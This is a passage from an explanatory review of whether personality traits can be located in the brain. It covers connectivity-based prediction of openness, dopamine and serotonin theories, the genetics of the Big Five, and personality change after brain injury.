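Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025), in *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, measured how much prediction accuracy improves with longer scans and more people. With 14-minute scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, they predicted a combined cognitive score with an accuracy of 0.33. Scanning the same number of people for 58 minutes raised this to 0.40, and scanning 700 people for 14 minutes raised it to 0.45.

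Scanning more people improves predictions because it makes the model's weights more accurate. Longer scans help by making the measurement of each person's connectivity less noisy, but they don't reduce the error from having too few people, so their benefit levels off sooner. Across 76 measures from nine data sets, about 900 people with 30-minute scans were enough to reach 80 per cent of the maximum accuracy, and about 2,500 people to reach 90 per cent.

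Dubois and colleagues used an hour of scanning from each of almost 900 people. If openness behaves like the average measure, their correlation of 0.24 was at least about 80 per cent of the maximum, so the maximum would be at most about 0.30, or 9 per cent of the variance. This is a rough estimate, because Ooi and colleagues' average only covers measures that fitted their formula well. For a questionnaire about aggression, which didn't fit, adding more people improved the prediction but longer scans made little difference. The researchers suspect that the relation between connectivity and some measures changes during a session, for example as people become drowsy.

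More recent work with the same approach has not improved on the 2018 result. In *Machine‐Learning Decomposition Identifies a Big Two Structure in Human Personality* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers regrouped the items of Big Five questionnaires into two broad dimensions. One combines neuroticism with openness and covers worry and daydreaming, and the other combines the remaining three traits. They then used 419,070 connections to predict the scores of 988 people from the Human Connectome Project on 180 mixtures of the two dimensions. The highest correlation was 0.223, for a mixture that was almost purely worry and daydreaming, which was better than their result for the Big Five.

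Ten cognitive test scores predicted personality slightly better than the connections did, with a correlation of up to 0.241. A set of 32 emotional and psychiatric measures reached 0.716, so asking people how anxious they are works much better than scanning their brains. The correlation is that high partly because mood and personality questionnaires cover some of the same things.

Large neural networks trained on many scans have not clearly helped predict lasting differences between people either. *Scaling Vision Transformers for Functional MRI with Flat Maps* (2025) compares such models with plain functional connectivity. The models struggled to beat it on four data sets about autism, ADHD, Alzheimer's disease and Parkinson's disease, but most of them did beat it at identifying what someone was doing or looking at in the scanner.

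### Reading a trait is not finding its realizer

If a future model predicted openness with a correlation of 0.9, that would be real progress on the test of location, because the model's weights would specify a pattern of connectivity that goes with the trait. Multiplying the strength of each of a person's connections by its weight and adding up the results is the same arithmetic that gives a language model's position along a persona direction. The prediction would also be some evidence of sameness, since weights learned from one group can predict the trait in another only if connectivity is related to the trait in the same way in both groups.

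Predicting openness accurately from a pattern of brain connectivity would not show that the pattern produces openness. Dubois and colleagues call such predictors "markers", and think even much more accurate ones would probably leave the mechanism unexplained. For example, open people might find it easier to entertain themselves in a scanner, while others doze off. A model could then predict openness from signs of drowsiness, but making people less drowsy wouldn't make them more open. To show that the pattern produces openness, researchers would have to change the pattern and see whether openness changed.

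The weights are also a poor guide to which connections matter. If two connections carry the same information, ridge regression splits the weight between them, and a connection can get a large weight just because it helps to cancel noise in another. Models that predict about equally well can weight the connections quite differently. Rosenblatt and colleagues compared models that did and did not correct for factors such as age and sex. Accuracy usually changed by 0.06 or less, but the correlation between the two models' weights was as low as 0.31, depending on the data set and the measure.

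Any signal for openness seems to be spread across many regions. When Rauland and colleagues predicted openness from one region's connections at a time, almost every region of the left hemisphere gave a slightly positive correlation, though none of the averages was above 0.12. This could happen if openness depended on many small features, but head movement, which the study didn't correct for, could also produce the same pattern.

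A brain mechanism may underlie a personality trait even when models fail to predict the trait from connectivity. Like the region-by-region tests, these models would miss a mechanism that is equally strong in everyone. They would also miss one that works in opposite ways in different people, because they apply the same weights to everyone.

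## Do personality traits reflect brain chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin?

A trait could be weakly linked to hundreds of brain connections and still have one main source, if that source were a chemical acting on all of them. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin are chemicals that small groups of cells release over large areas of the brain, where they change how strongly many circuits respond to their inputs. The cells that release dopamine sit mainly in two neighbouring regions of the midbrain, but their fibres reach much of the frontal cortex and many deeper structures. If a trait depended on such a system, researchers could identify its basis without tying it to a particular brain region.

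The most developed theory of this kind comes from Colin DeYoung, who led the 2010 study of brain volume. It links dopamine to extraversion and openness, and serotonin to what the other three traits have in common.

### The person as a control system

Cybernetics is the study of systems that pursue goals and correct themselves using feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off. DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, treats a person as a far more complicated cybernetic system with a cycle of five stages. A goal becomes active, and the person selects an action, carries it out, interprets the outcome and compares it with the goal. If the two don't match, the person tries something else or gives up the goal. Most of these stages run at the same time, but describing them as a cycle is convenient because people can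 rarely carry out more than one action at once.

The system consists of mechanisms that everyone has, which run the cycle whatever the goal, and a memory that holds particular goals, knowledge and strategies, such as wanting to become a dentist and knowing how to apply. DeYoung defines traits as variation in the settings of the mechanisms, much as two thermostats with the same target can differ in how far the temperature has to drop before they react. He calls differences in the contents of memory characteristic adaptations, and these include most of what people believe about themselves.

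The theory therefore tries to answer both questions about Ann at once. The invented alarm circuit was equally strong in everyone, but according to DeYoung, real mechanisms of this kind vary in strength from person to person, and the Big Five traits describe these differences.

| Trait | What varies in the control system | Higher trait |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Pursuit of rewards | Plasticity |
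| Openness | Exploration of ideas and perceptions | Plasticity |
| Neuroticism | Defensive reaction to threat and uncertainty | Stability (reversed) |
| Agreeableness | Cooperation with other people | Stability |
| Conscientiousness | Persistence with goals despite distraction | Stability |

The two higher traits, plasticity and stability, come from correlations among the Big Five. Extraverted people tend to be somewhat more open, and DeYoung calls what these traits share plasticity. Conscientious people tend to be more agreeable and less neurotic, and what those three traits share is called stability. A control system needs both, because it has to keep working towards its goals but also find new ones when circumstances change. The two aren't opposites, and they appear to be uncorrelated when several people rate the same person. In a sample of middle-aged Americans, the activities that plasticity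 predicted best included planning a party, attending a public lecture and writing a love letter.

DeYoung proposes that serotonin underlies stability and dopamine underlies plasticity, but he admits that this hierarchy is too simple. Most of the overlap between extraversion and openness comes from two narrower traits, assertiveness and intellectual engagement, which correlate at about 0.5. Both also correlate strongly with industriousness, a part of conscientiousness, which the hierarchy places under stability.

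### Dopamine for rewards and dopamine for information

In *The neuromodulator of exploration*, DeYoung (2013) argues that dopamine has one general function, which is to make people explore when something is uncertain but promising. Part of his reasoning is that anything that changes how much dopamine the brain makes tends to affect every region that uses it, so dopamine probably would not have evolved conflicting functions.

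The theory relies on Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' distinction between two types of dopamine cell. Value cells fire more when something is better than expected and less when it is worse, while salience cells fire more in both cases. If someone opens a letter from the tax office and finds an unexpected refund, both types become more active. If they find an unexpected fine, the salience cells become more active and the value cells fire below their normal rate. This would make the person think hard about what went wrong without encouraging them to seek similar outcomes.

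DeYoung links the value cells to extraversion and the salience cells to openness. In his theory, extraverts respond strongly to the chance of a particular reward, such as status or company, while open people respond strongly to the chance of learning something. The link to openness requires information to be rewarding in itself, and there is some evidence for this from an experiment in which people gave up limited resources to learn the answers to trivia questions. The overall level of dopamine should affect both types of cell, which would explain why extraversion and openness tend to go together.

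In this account, dopamine produces wanting rather than pleasure. Amphetamine increases dopamine and usually makes people feel good, but a drug that blocks the brain's opioids removes that pleasure.

DeYoung's 2013 evidence was mostly indirect. For extraversion, he cited drug studies, links to brain volume that larger studies have since failed to confirm, and fMRI studies of fewer than 20 people, which he called inconclusive. For openness, he cited the better performance of more open people on tests of working memory, which depends on dopamine, and two studies of dopamine genes, a type of study with a poor record of replication. His only evidence for plasticity was the evidence for extraversion and openness, the two traits that make it up.

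### Drugs that should affect extraverts differently

Changing someone's dopamine can change their behaviour. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine-producing cells, took up more creative activities when they started dopamine medication and dropped some of them when doctors lowered the dose. This is evidence of dopamine's effects within a person, but it doesn't explain why some people are more creative than others.

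To test the theory, researchers need to show that a drug's effect depends on the trait. They usually assume that performance is best at a medium level of dopamine. Suppose a person's score on a task is 100 − 10(*d* − 5)², where *d* is their dopamine level. An introvert with a level of 4 and an extravert with a level of 6 both score 90. A drug that raises dopamine by 1 improves the introvert's score to 100 and reduces the extravert's to 60. A drug that lowers dopamine by 1 does the reverse.

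Several studies have found reversals like this with sulpiride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor. It made extraverts worse and introverts better at a working memory task and at catching virtual balls. These results are hard to interpret, though, because sulpiride's effect depends on the dose. Some of the receptors it blocks are on the dopamine cells themselves, where they limit dopamine release. Researchers think that low doses mainly block these receptors, which raises dopamine, while high doses stop other cells from responding to it.

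Ohmann, Kuper and Wacker (2020) ran a larger test in *A low dosage of the dopamine D2-receptor antagonist sulpiride affects effort allocation*. They gave 102 young men a low dose of sulpiride (200 mg) and another 101 a placebo. About three hours later, the men pressed a space bar as often as they liked in 20-second rounds. Each press added 1 to 5 cents to a possible prize, and the screen showed whether their chance of winning it was 12, 50 or 88 per cent. The researchers expected sulpiride to make introverts work harder and extraverts work less hard.

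Sulpiride instead reduced effort by about 4 presses per round, from an average of about 121, and extraversion made no significant difference to this effect. Extraverts pressed slightly more often overall, as one would expect of people who care more about rewards. But the correlation between extraversion and effort was 0.09 with the placebo and 0.21 with sulpiride, a difference that could easily be due to chance and is in the opposite direction to the prediction. The drug also slowed the men down in rounds with no money at stake. The researchers adjusted for this, but slower movement may still explain part of the apparent drop in motivation. Because the drug affects movement as well as motivation, it also does badly on the test of control.

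The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a complete reversal, such as a correlation of 0.2 in one group and −0.2 in the other. If the true correlations were half as large, the chance would be about 29 per cent. At least in this task, the result is strong evidence against a large effect of the kind earlier studies reported, but not against a modest one.

The same experiment tested openness. About an hour and a half after taking the capsule, the men did four tests of divergent thinking, such as listing as many uses for a cushion as they could. Käckenmester, Bott and Wacker (2019), in *Openness to experience predicts dopamine effects on divergent thinking*, analysed the results of 193 of them. More open men had more ideas if they had taken sulpiride (r = 0.304), but not if they had taken the placebo (r = −0.002). The difference was significant (p = 0.029), but not quite when the researchers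 accounted for extraversion (p = 0.059).

This is the best drug evidence for a link between dopamine and openness, but the placebo result is a problem because many earlier studies found that open people do better at divergent thinking even without a drug. If the placebo group had shown a correlation of 0.2, the difference between the groups would have been far from significant. Käckenmester and colleagues suggest that the setting, perhaps including the presence of two female experimenters, raised the men's dopamine and pushed the most open men above the level at which they perform best. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

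Their explanation also requires sulpiride to have lowered dopamine, bringing the most open men back to their best level. That fits the drop in effort on the space bar task. But Ohmann and colleagues had predicted that the same capsule would raise dopamine, and some earlier results for extraversion make more sense if it does. If researchers can decide afterwards whether the drug raised or lowered dopamine, and on which side of the peak people started, they can explain an interaction in either direction. The lack of an interaction with extraversion is harder to explain.

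Neither result tests the proposed split between value and salience cells, because a drug taken by mouth reaches both. In the space bar task, men who scored higher in openness also pressed more often when the chance of winning was low. This is one reason to doubt the split, since the theory links the pursuit of money mainly to extraversion.

### Brain responses to winning a dollar

If extraverts have more responsive value cells, their brains should react more strongly to rewards. *An fMRI investigation of the relations between Extraversion, internalizing psychopathology* (Hyatt, Hallowell and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,050 participants from the Human Connectome Project. In the scanner, people guessed whether a hidden card was higher or lower than 5, winning $1 if right and losing 50 cents if wrong. The game was rigged so that everyone won and lost equally often. The researchers subtracted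 the brain's response to losses from its response to wins in 21 regions, and compared the result with each person's traits.

No trait had a significant link with the response in any region. Of the 189 correlations for extraversion and two of its components, including those from separate analyses of men and women, 183 were 0.05 or smaller. The study had a 67 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 in the full sample at a strict threshold of p < 0.005, and would almost certainly have detected one of 0.2.

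Subtracting responses to losses from responses to wins should suit the theory's prediction about extraversion, since value cells respond to wins and losses in opposite ways. It is a bad test of the prediction about openness, because salience cells respond to both and the subtraction would cancel much of their activity. The more serious problem for extraversion is that people's responses in this task aren't very consistent from one scan to the next. If the reliability were 0.3, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.1. Hyatt and colleagues point out that the earlier studies with positive findings have the same weakness, and most had fewer than 20 participants.

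Two studies used scalp recordings of electrical activity to measure the correlation between extraversion and the brain's response to unexpected rewards. The correlation was 0.26 in the study of 100 people and 0.06 in the study of 371.

### Counting receptors

Blood oxygen is an indirect sign of dopamine activity. Positron emission tomography (PET) is more direct. Researchers inject a small amount of a radioactive substance that attaches to one type of receptor, then measure how much of it collects in each brain region. The scans are expensive and expose people to radiation, so samples are usually small.

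In 2014 a team in Stockholm reported that people with more available dopamine D1 receptors in the striatum, a deep brain region involved in reward, scored higher on social desirability (r = 0.54). That scale combines friendliness with low dominance and isn't one of the Big Five traits. When the team tried to replicate the finding in 26 men, the correlation was −0.12 (Plavén-Sigray, Matheson and colleagues, 2018, *Is dopamine D1 receptor availability related to social behavior?*). The new data were about 12 times as likely if there was no correlation as if the original correlation was real. The correlation between physical aggression and D1 receptor availability in part of the striatum also shrank, from −0.51 to −0.09. The men in the second study were all young and healthy, which may have hidden a weaker link, but a correlation as strong as 0.54 now looks very unlikely.

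Serotonin has a similar record. In *No evidence for a role of the serotonin 4 receptor*, Stenbæk, Dam and colleagues (2017) scanned 69 healthy people to measure this receptor. It seems to become less available when serotonin levels stay high, so its availability can serve as a rough gauge of serotonin across the brain. Availability had no significant link with any of the Big Five traits. An overall measure from four brain regions explained about 0.1 per cent or less of the variation in each of the three traits that make up stability. The researchers didn't test stability itself, and a sample of 69 has only about a 38 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Still, if serotonin levels were the main reason people differ in stability, the scans should have shown some sign of it.

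Results for neuroticism are more encouraging in other parts of the serotonin system. Stenbæk and colleagues describe a study of 83 people in which those higher in neuroticism had more available serotonin 2A receptors, the type that psychedelics act on. One study of 34 people linked neuroticism to the 1A receptor, but two others found no link. A study of 50 people linked the protein that clears serotonin away to openness, a trait that DeYoung's theory assigns to dopamine.

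There is also a dispute about whether stability is a real trait that serotonin could explain. In 2019 Wright and colleagues reported a link between stability and a marker of serotonin function. The psychology blog Replication Index objects that studies like this tend to present a preferred model without testing it against rivals. If a serotonin marker correlates weakly with neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness, one trait may underlie all three, or the marker may be linked to each separately.

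Low serotonin may not have a fixed effect on behaviour. Researchers can lower serotonin for a few hours with a diet that lacks tryptophan, which the body needs to make it. According to *Harnessing temperament to elucidate the complexities of serotonin function*, a review by Kanen, Robbins and Trofimova, the effects of changing serotonin depend on the situation and on the person's existing temperament. This fits the idea that serotonin is related to personality, but not the simpler idea that more serotonin means more stability.

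### What would count against the theory

DeYoung's theory organizes the evidence well. It explains why extraversion and openness tend to go together, and it gives each trait a possible function in pursuing goals. Dopamine and serotonin very probably affect the behaviour the traits describe. There is much weaker evidence that differences in these chemicals explain why one person is more extraverted or more stable than another, and the larger studies have mostly been disappointing.

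A failure to find any link between plasticity and dopamine levels across the brain would count heavily against the theory. DeYoung said in 2013 that future studies might test this directly. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 would take about 194 people, more than twice as many as in any of the PET studies above. If researchers found no link in a sample of that size, differences in overall dopamine could at most be a small part of plasticity. The theory would also be in serious doubt if dopamine were just as closely related to agreeableness as to extraversion.

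Defenders of the dopamine theory of extraversion can reply that the existing tests measured the wrong thing, since dopamine has more to do with wanting a reward than with getting it, and the card game measured people's response to money they had already won. Ohmann and colleagues suggest that the timing of the dose may matter, and that extraversion may change sulpiride's effect on working memory more than its effect on effort. These objections are reasonable, and the first follows from the theory, but they would be more convincing if researchers specified the right task, dose and timing before seeing the results. Ohmann and colleagues also recommend combining drug studies with PET scans, which could show what the drug had done in each person's brain. Researchers would then have much less room to decide afterwards whether it had raised or lowered dopamine.

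## What does the genetics of personality say about where it is realized?

Studies of dopamine and serotonin start with a chemical and look for its effects on personality, whereas genetic studies can start with the trait. Researchers search people's DNA for differences associated with the trait, without relying on any theory of the brain, and then check which tissues and cells use the genes involved. Thousands of DNA differences contribute, each very slightly, but the trait need not be spread just as thinly across the brain.

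### What twins show

Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. Suppose genes account for a fraction *h*² of the variation in a trait, and growing up in the same home accounts for a fraction *c*². If genetic effects simply add up, identical twins should correlate at *h*² + *c*² and fraternal twins at *h*²/2 + *c*². The difference between these correlations is *h*²/2, so doubling it gives *h*², the trait's heritability.

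For example, suppose identical twins correlate at 0.45 in neuroticism and fraternal twins at 0.25. Heritability is then 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. The shared home accounts for 0.05 of the variation, and the remaining 0.55 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including separate experiences, chance and errors in the questionnaire. In their review, Schwaba and colleagues put the real heritability of personality traits at about 30 to 60 per cent. They also report that growing up in the same home typically doesn't make people more alike in personality.

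Heritability describes differences within a population. A heritability of 40 per cent for neuroticism bears on why Ann is more anxious than Bob, but it doesn't mean that 40 per cent of Ann's neuroticism comes from her genes. For example, genes build legs, but the number of legs has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one to an accident or disease. Heritability also depends on circumstances, and would rise if everyone's lives became more alike. Genetic effects can also involve things outside the body. If a genetic taste for thrills leads to antisocial behaviour mainly in permissive homes, a standard twin study counts that interaction as genetic.

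### From candidate genes to the whole genome

In the late 1990s, researchers began testing individual genes that seemed likely to affect personality. They often studied 5-HTT, the gene for the protein that clears away serotonin. Most samples were small, and researchers often didn't correct for the number of variants they tested. Schwaba and colleagues report that nearly all of the links found in these studies failed to replicate, and that large meta-analyses later showed that most were false positives.

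A genome-wide association study tests for links between a trait and millions of positions in the genome where people commonly differ by one letter of DNA. Each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given letter, and the study estimates how much the trait changes with each copy. A link counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. Neighbouring letters tend to pass from parent to child together, so a significant variant marks a stretch of DNA linked to the trait but may not itself be the cause.

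The first studies of this kind found little. One in 2010, which examined the Big Five in 4,000 Italians, found no significant variants. Gupta, Galimberti and colleagues (2024), in *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits*, combined data from about 224,000 American veterans with earlier samples, for a total of up to 682,688 people. They found 208 regions of the genome linked to neuroticism, the trait with the largest sample, but only 14 for extraversion, 7 for openness, 3 for agreeableness and 2 for conscientiousness.

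The largest study so far appeared in *Nature* in September 2026. *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), which Ted Schwaba also led, pooled 46 groups of participants, with between 611,037 and 1.14 million people for each trait. It identified 1,260 lead variants, 824 of them new. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues had released a preprint of the study in 2025, under the title *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study*, with almost the same results:

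| Trait | People | Lead variants | Differences explained by common variants | Differences predicted in new samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 662,617 | 258 | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Agreeableness | 611,037 | 39 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Conscientiousness | 641,167 | 131 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Neuroticism | 1,136,711 | 703 | 8.3% | 2.6% |
| Openness | 611,985 | 126 | 7.4% | 2.9% |

The fourth column shows an estimate of how much all common variants explain together, including those too weak to detect individually. For the last column, the researchers combined each person's variants into a weighted sum, as the connectivity models do with brain connections, and tested this score in five new samples. The score explains much less than the fourth column's estimate because its weights are noisy.

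The score correlated with extraversion at about 0.19, so if we pick two people at random, the one with the higher score is more extraverted about 56 per cent of the time. For openness the correlation was 0.17, below the 0.24 that Dubois and colleagues got from an hour of brain scanning.

Each copy of the typical lead variant for extraversion shifts a person by 0.009 standard deviations, or from the 50th percentile to the 50.35th. If both versions of the variant are equally common, detecting such an effect takes about 194,000 people in a single planned test and nearly a million at the genome-wide threshold. Small studies of candidate genes therefore had no realistic chance of detecting effects this size. By one estimate in the preprint, each trait depends on the equivalent of about 16,000 independent variants. All five traits except neuroticism are at least as polygenic (dependent on many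 variants) as 31 of 32 other characteristics in an earlier comparison, including smoking and schizophrenia risk.

These variants affect more than how people see themselves. In Estonia, 73,983 people rated their own personality, and friends or relatives rated 20,269 people. The genetic effects on self-ratings and on ratings by others correlated at 0.84 on average.

### Are the variants causes?

A genetic variant can be correlated with a trait without affecting it. If a variant is more common in one part of a country, and people there are less open for cultural reasons, the variant will seem to reduce openness. Comparing siblings largely avoids this problem, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a stretch of DNA at random.

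The *Nature* study ran a separate genome-wide analysis within families, with up to 50,725 people, and also tested whether the scores predicted differences within pairs of fraternal twins. The twin with the higher score tended to be higher in the trait, and the effect was almost as strong within pairs as in the general population (0.158 compared with 0.165). For educational attainment, the effect within families is only about 60 per cent as strong as in the general population.

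This check rules out large distortions better than small ones, as a referee pointed out in Nature's *Peer Review File*, and the researchers toned down their conclusions accordingly. For neuroticism, the effects within families correlated at only 0.75 with those in the whole population. But there is strong evidence that most of the links reflect real effects of inherited DNA.

### The missing heritability

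Common variants explain less than 10 per cent of the differences between people in each trait, while twin studies attribute 30 to 60 per cent to genes. Unreliable questionnaires account for a small part of the gap. Among questionnaires of typical reliability in the *Nature* study, common variants explain 9.3 to 13.3 per cent. Genome-wide studies also miss rare variants and larger rearrangements of DNA, which might have stronger effects.

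Another possibility is that genetic effects don't simply add up. Identical twins are often more than twice as similar in personality as fraternal twins. If the correlations were 0.45 and 0.20, the twin formula would give a heritability of 0.50, but heritability can't exceed the identical twins' correlation of 0.45. Some effects may depend on combinations of variants, which fraternal twins seldom share in full. Alternatively, the twin estimates may be too high. In Live Science's *1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*, Michel Nivard, one of the researchers, said that twins tend to rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics.

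One method avoids that last problem. Full siblings share about 40 to 60 per cent of the DNA that varies between people, and researchers can test whether pairs who share more are also more alike. Siblings don't know their own percentage, so it can hardly influence their questionnaire answers. In a reply to referees in Nature's peer review file, Schwaba's team cites heritabilities from this method of 34 per cent for well-being, 44 per cent for risk-taking and 48 per cent for a question about talking versus listening. This suggests that genome-wide studies miss a lot of genetic influence and that twin studies weren't wildly wrong. But these were the only such estimates for personality, and none covers a whole Big Five trait.

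### Which cells use the genes

Genes active in the brain account for a disproportionate share of the heritability of personality, while those active in the thyroid, blood or skin account for almost none, according to the review by Schwaba and colleagues. In their preprint, the genetic links were concentrated in genes active in the prefrontal cortex for every trait except agreeableness, and in certain genes active in neurons for all five traits. Gupta and colleagues compared genetic variants with gene activity in blood and various brain regions, and found the most links in the frontal cortex, the cerebellum and the caudate, a deep region involved in movement and reward.

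The preprint found little support for the dopamine and serotonin theories of personality. Genes typical of the cells that release these chemicals were not among those most strongly linked to personality. One referee counted this among the study's most profound findings. The result is good evidence against the idea that people differ in extraversion mainly because their dopamine cells differ. But a genetic variant could also change how cells in the frontal cortex respond to dopamine, and this test would probably miss that effect.

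The traits don't seem to have separate cellular machinery either. In the preprint, 82 per cent of the identified regions of the genome were linked to only one trait. But when the researchers ranked groups of genes by the strength of their link to each trait, the rankings were similar across traits, with an average correlation of 0.72. Different variants seem to affect the different traits through much the same kinds of genes.

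None of this locates a trait in the prefrontal cortex. Most genes active there are also active in other regions, and a variant may have its main effect before birth, while the brain is forming. It can also be hard to tell which gene is responsible. Gupta and colleagues highlight *CRHR1*, which makes a receptor involved in the stress response, as a possible contributor to neuroticism. But *CRHR1* lies in a long stretch of chromosome 17 that some people carry in reverse order. People tend to inherit this stretch as a block, so any of several genes in it could be responsible for the link to neuroticism.

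### Many causes can act through one structure

Suppose 10,000 variants each make the invented alarm circuit slightly stronger or weaker, and that people differ in nothing else that affects anxiety. A genome-wide study of anxiety would find thousands of tiny effects, yet every difference in anxiety would come from one circuit. Short-sightedness is a real example. Hundreds of common variants affect it, but most short-sighted people have the same problem in the same place, an eyeball that is slightly too long.

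A single gene can also have effects throughout the brain. In phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease, both copies of one gene are faulty, so the liver can't break down an amino acid found in most protein. Without a special diet, the amino acid builds up in the blood and causes widespread damage to the developing brain. The resulting disability isn't located in a single brain region, or in the liver, where the gene mainly works.

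Almost any structure takes many genes to build, so we should expect thousands of small genetic effects whether a trait depends on one circuit or on the whole cortex. We can therefore infer very little from the number of genetic causes about how localized a trait is in the brain. The weak correlations between traits and brain regions are better evidence against a single location, because they come from measurements of the brain itself.

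Genetics can show whether variants affect the parts of a trait together or separately. If neuroticism were one underlying variable, a variant that raised it should affect answers to every question about neuroticism, most strongly those that reflect it best. If worry, guilt and loneliness only tended to cause one another, variants should affect them unevenly. The review by Schwaba and colleagues describes a test with a 12-item questionnaire. Many variants affected the items in proportion to how well each reflects neuroticism, but others were linked to worry, nervousness and tenseness and not to loneliness or guilt.

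This is some evidence that many genetic effects on neuroticism pass through something in common. The common factor could be a brain circuit, a chemical, a property of neurons everywhere, or a tendency to answer questions pessimistically. Genes may also affect personality partly through influences outside the brain, such as where people live. In the preprint, people whose DNA predicted high openness were more likely to have moved to cosmopolitan neighbourhoods by later adulthood, and living there might make them even more open.

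### No single switch

The genetic evidence supports the view that no single molecular switch accounts for ordinary differences in a personality trait. If one common variant explained even 1 per cent of the differences, the 2010 study of 4,000 Italians would have had about an 80 per cent chance of finding it, and the recent studies would almost certainly have found it. No common variant with an effect that large has been found. Rare mutations might still have large effects on the few people who carry them. Genetic studies, like the brain studies, would also miss a molecule that works identically in everyone.

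Individual variants would also do badly on the test of control, because changing one would barely affect the trait and would probably affect other things as well. Schwaba and colleagues describe a study of impulsive and rule-breaking behaviour in which 93 per cent of the 579 lead variants were in places in the genome that earlier studies had linked to other characteristics.

People with the same level of a trait can also have very different DNA. If extraversion depended on 16,000 variants, with both letters equally common at each position, two unrelated people who were equally extraverted would still differ at about 10,000 of them. Their brains might produce extraversion in different ways, or the different variants might have built much the same circuit.

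## Can damage to one part of the brain change someone's personality?

After a brain injury, friends and relatives can compare the person with how they were before, whereas scans and genetic studies compare different people. The most famous case is Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont. On 13 September 1848, an explosion blew an iron rod through his head and destroyed much of his left frontal lobe. He recovered within about two months and lived for almost twelve more years. *A Wonderful Skull*, a notice printed in 1868, records that many surgeons had refused to believe the story.

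Most of what we know about Gage's personality comes from John Harlow, the local doctor who treated him. Harlow wrote that Gage had been shrewd, energetic and persistent before the accident. Afterwards he was "fitful, irreverent" and impatient with advice, and kept making plans and abandoning them. His friends said he was "no longer Gage". According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Harlow also reported that Gage became very fond of children, horses and dogs. This is hard to reconcile with a 2026 paper, *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, which describes him as no longer concerned with other people's feelings.

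Harlow published this description 20 years after the accident and eight years after Gage died. *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* calls it vague and contrasts it with that of Henry Bigelow, a Harvard surgeon who examined Gage about a year after the accident and described him as fully recovered. Harlow and Bigelow disagreed about whether mental functions are located in specific parts of the brain, and each may have seen what he expected. Nobody gave Gage a detailed psychological assessment.

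Later writers made the change more dramatic. *Phineas Gage's great legacy*, for example, says that Gage could no longer hold a steady job and became a circus attraction. The historian Malcolm Macmillan found that many such reports are anecdotal and largely wrong. *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, which draws on Macmillan's work, describes a man who held several jobs, spent years in South America and looks well dressed and confident in his portraits. One of those jobs was driving stagecoaches, which would have been very hard for someone as reckless as some accounts suggest. Gage's personality probably changed, at least for a time, but there is little evidence that he permanently lost his old personality. Only his skull survives, so nobody can be sure exactly which tissue the rod destroyed.

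### Better evidence than Gage

Researchers often place Gage's injury in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. EVR, the financial controller of a house-building firm, is a better-documented patient with damage there, and had surgery to remove a tumour. *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* reports that he performed normally on cognitive tests afterwards, but lost his social tact, went bankrupt, and lost his wife and friends. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio, who described the case, called the change "acquired sociopathy". Other researchers have since reported similar changes after damage to other areas, including the outer side of the prefrontal cortex, the front of the temporal lobes and the hypothalamus.

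To find out whether damage to one region affects personality more than damage to others, researchers need to measure change in the same way in patients with different lesions (areas of damaged tissue). Joseph Barrash and colleagues at the University of Iowa developed a questionnaire for this, the Iowa Scales of Personality Change. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* explains that a close relative rates the patient on 30 characteristics, both as they were before the damage and as they are now. Four of the characteristics, including vanity and frugality, don't normally change after brain damage, so a relative who reports large changes in them may be overestimating change in general.

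In 2022 Barrash and colleagues compared patients with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Unstable emotions were associated with ventromedial and orbitofrontal damage, and disinhibited behaviour with damage to other frontal areas. This is some evidence that the location of the damage affects which changes occur, though it doesn't fit the popular idea that ventromedial damage mainly removes inhibition.

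*Forensic psychiatric analysis of organic personality disorders after craniocerebral injury in Shanghai* makes a much larger but cruder comparison among 1,027 people whom forensic psychiatrists examined after head injuries. Of the 545 with damage to the frontal or temporal lobes, 53 per cent had developed a personality disorder, compared with 11 per cent of the 482 without such damage. The gap is too large to be chance, but people with frontal or temporal damage may also have had worse injuries overall. The comparison also groups two large parts of the brain together.

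Burns, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Personality change after traumatic brain injury*, reviewed 101 studies of head injuries. About 29 per cent of patients had a diagnosable personality disorder caused by the injury. With looser definitions of personality change, the figure was 68 per cent, or 43 per cent after correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished. The changes usually lasted. In one group of severely injured patients, relatives reported a changed personality in 60 per cent after one year and 74 per cent after five.

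The review found no reliable link between particular lesions and particular personality changes. Frontal damage was common in the published cases of almost every kind of change, including irritability (8 of 11 cases), impulsivity (5 of 5) and apathy (5 of 5). This may partly be because doctors expect frontal damage to change personality and write up the cases that fit. In a study of 28 patients, neuroticism scores rose regardless of where the damage was.

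It is also unclear how much of this is change in the Big Five traits. Two studies that gave patients a standard Big Five questionnaire found few changes in the first year. Another study followed 19 severely injured patients for five years. In that study, 69 per cent of the patients and 80 per cent of the relatives said the patient's personality had changed, but they agreed on almost none of the specific changes except that the patient had become less excitable. Some patients may not notice how they have changed. Relatives may also count depression and exhaustion, which are common after a head injury, as changes in personality.

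### When relatives say someone is a different person

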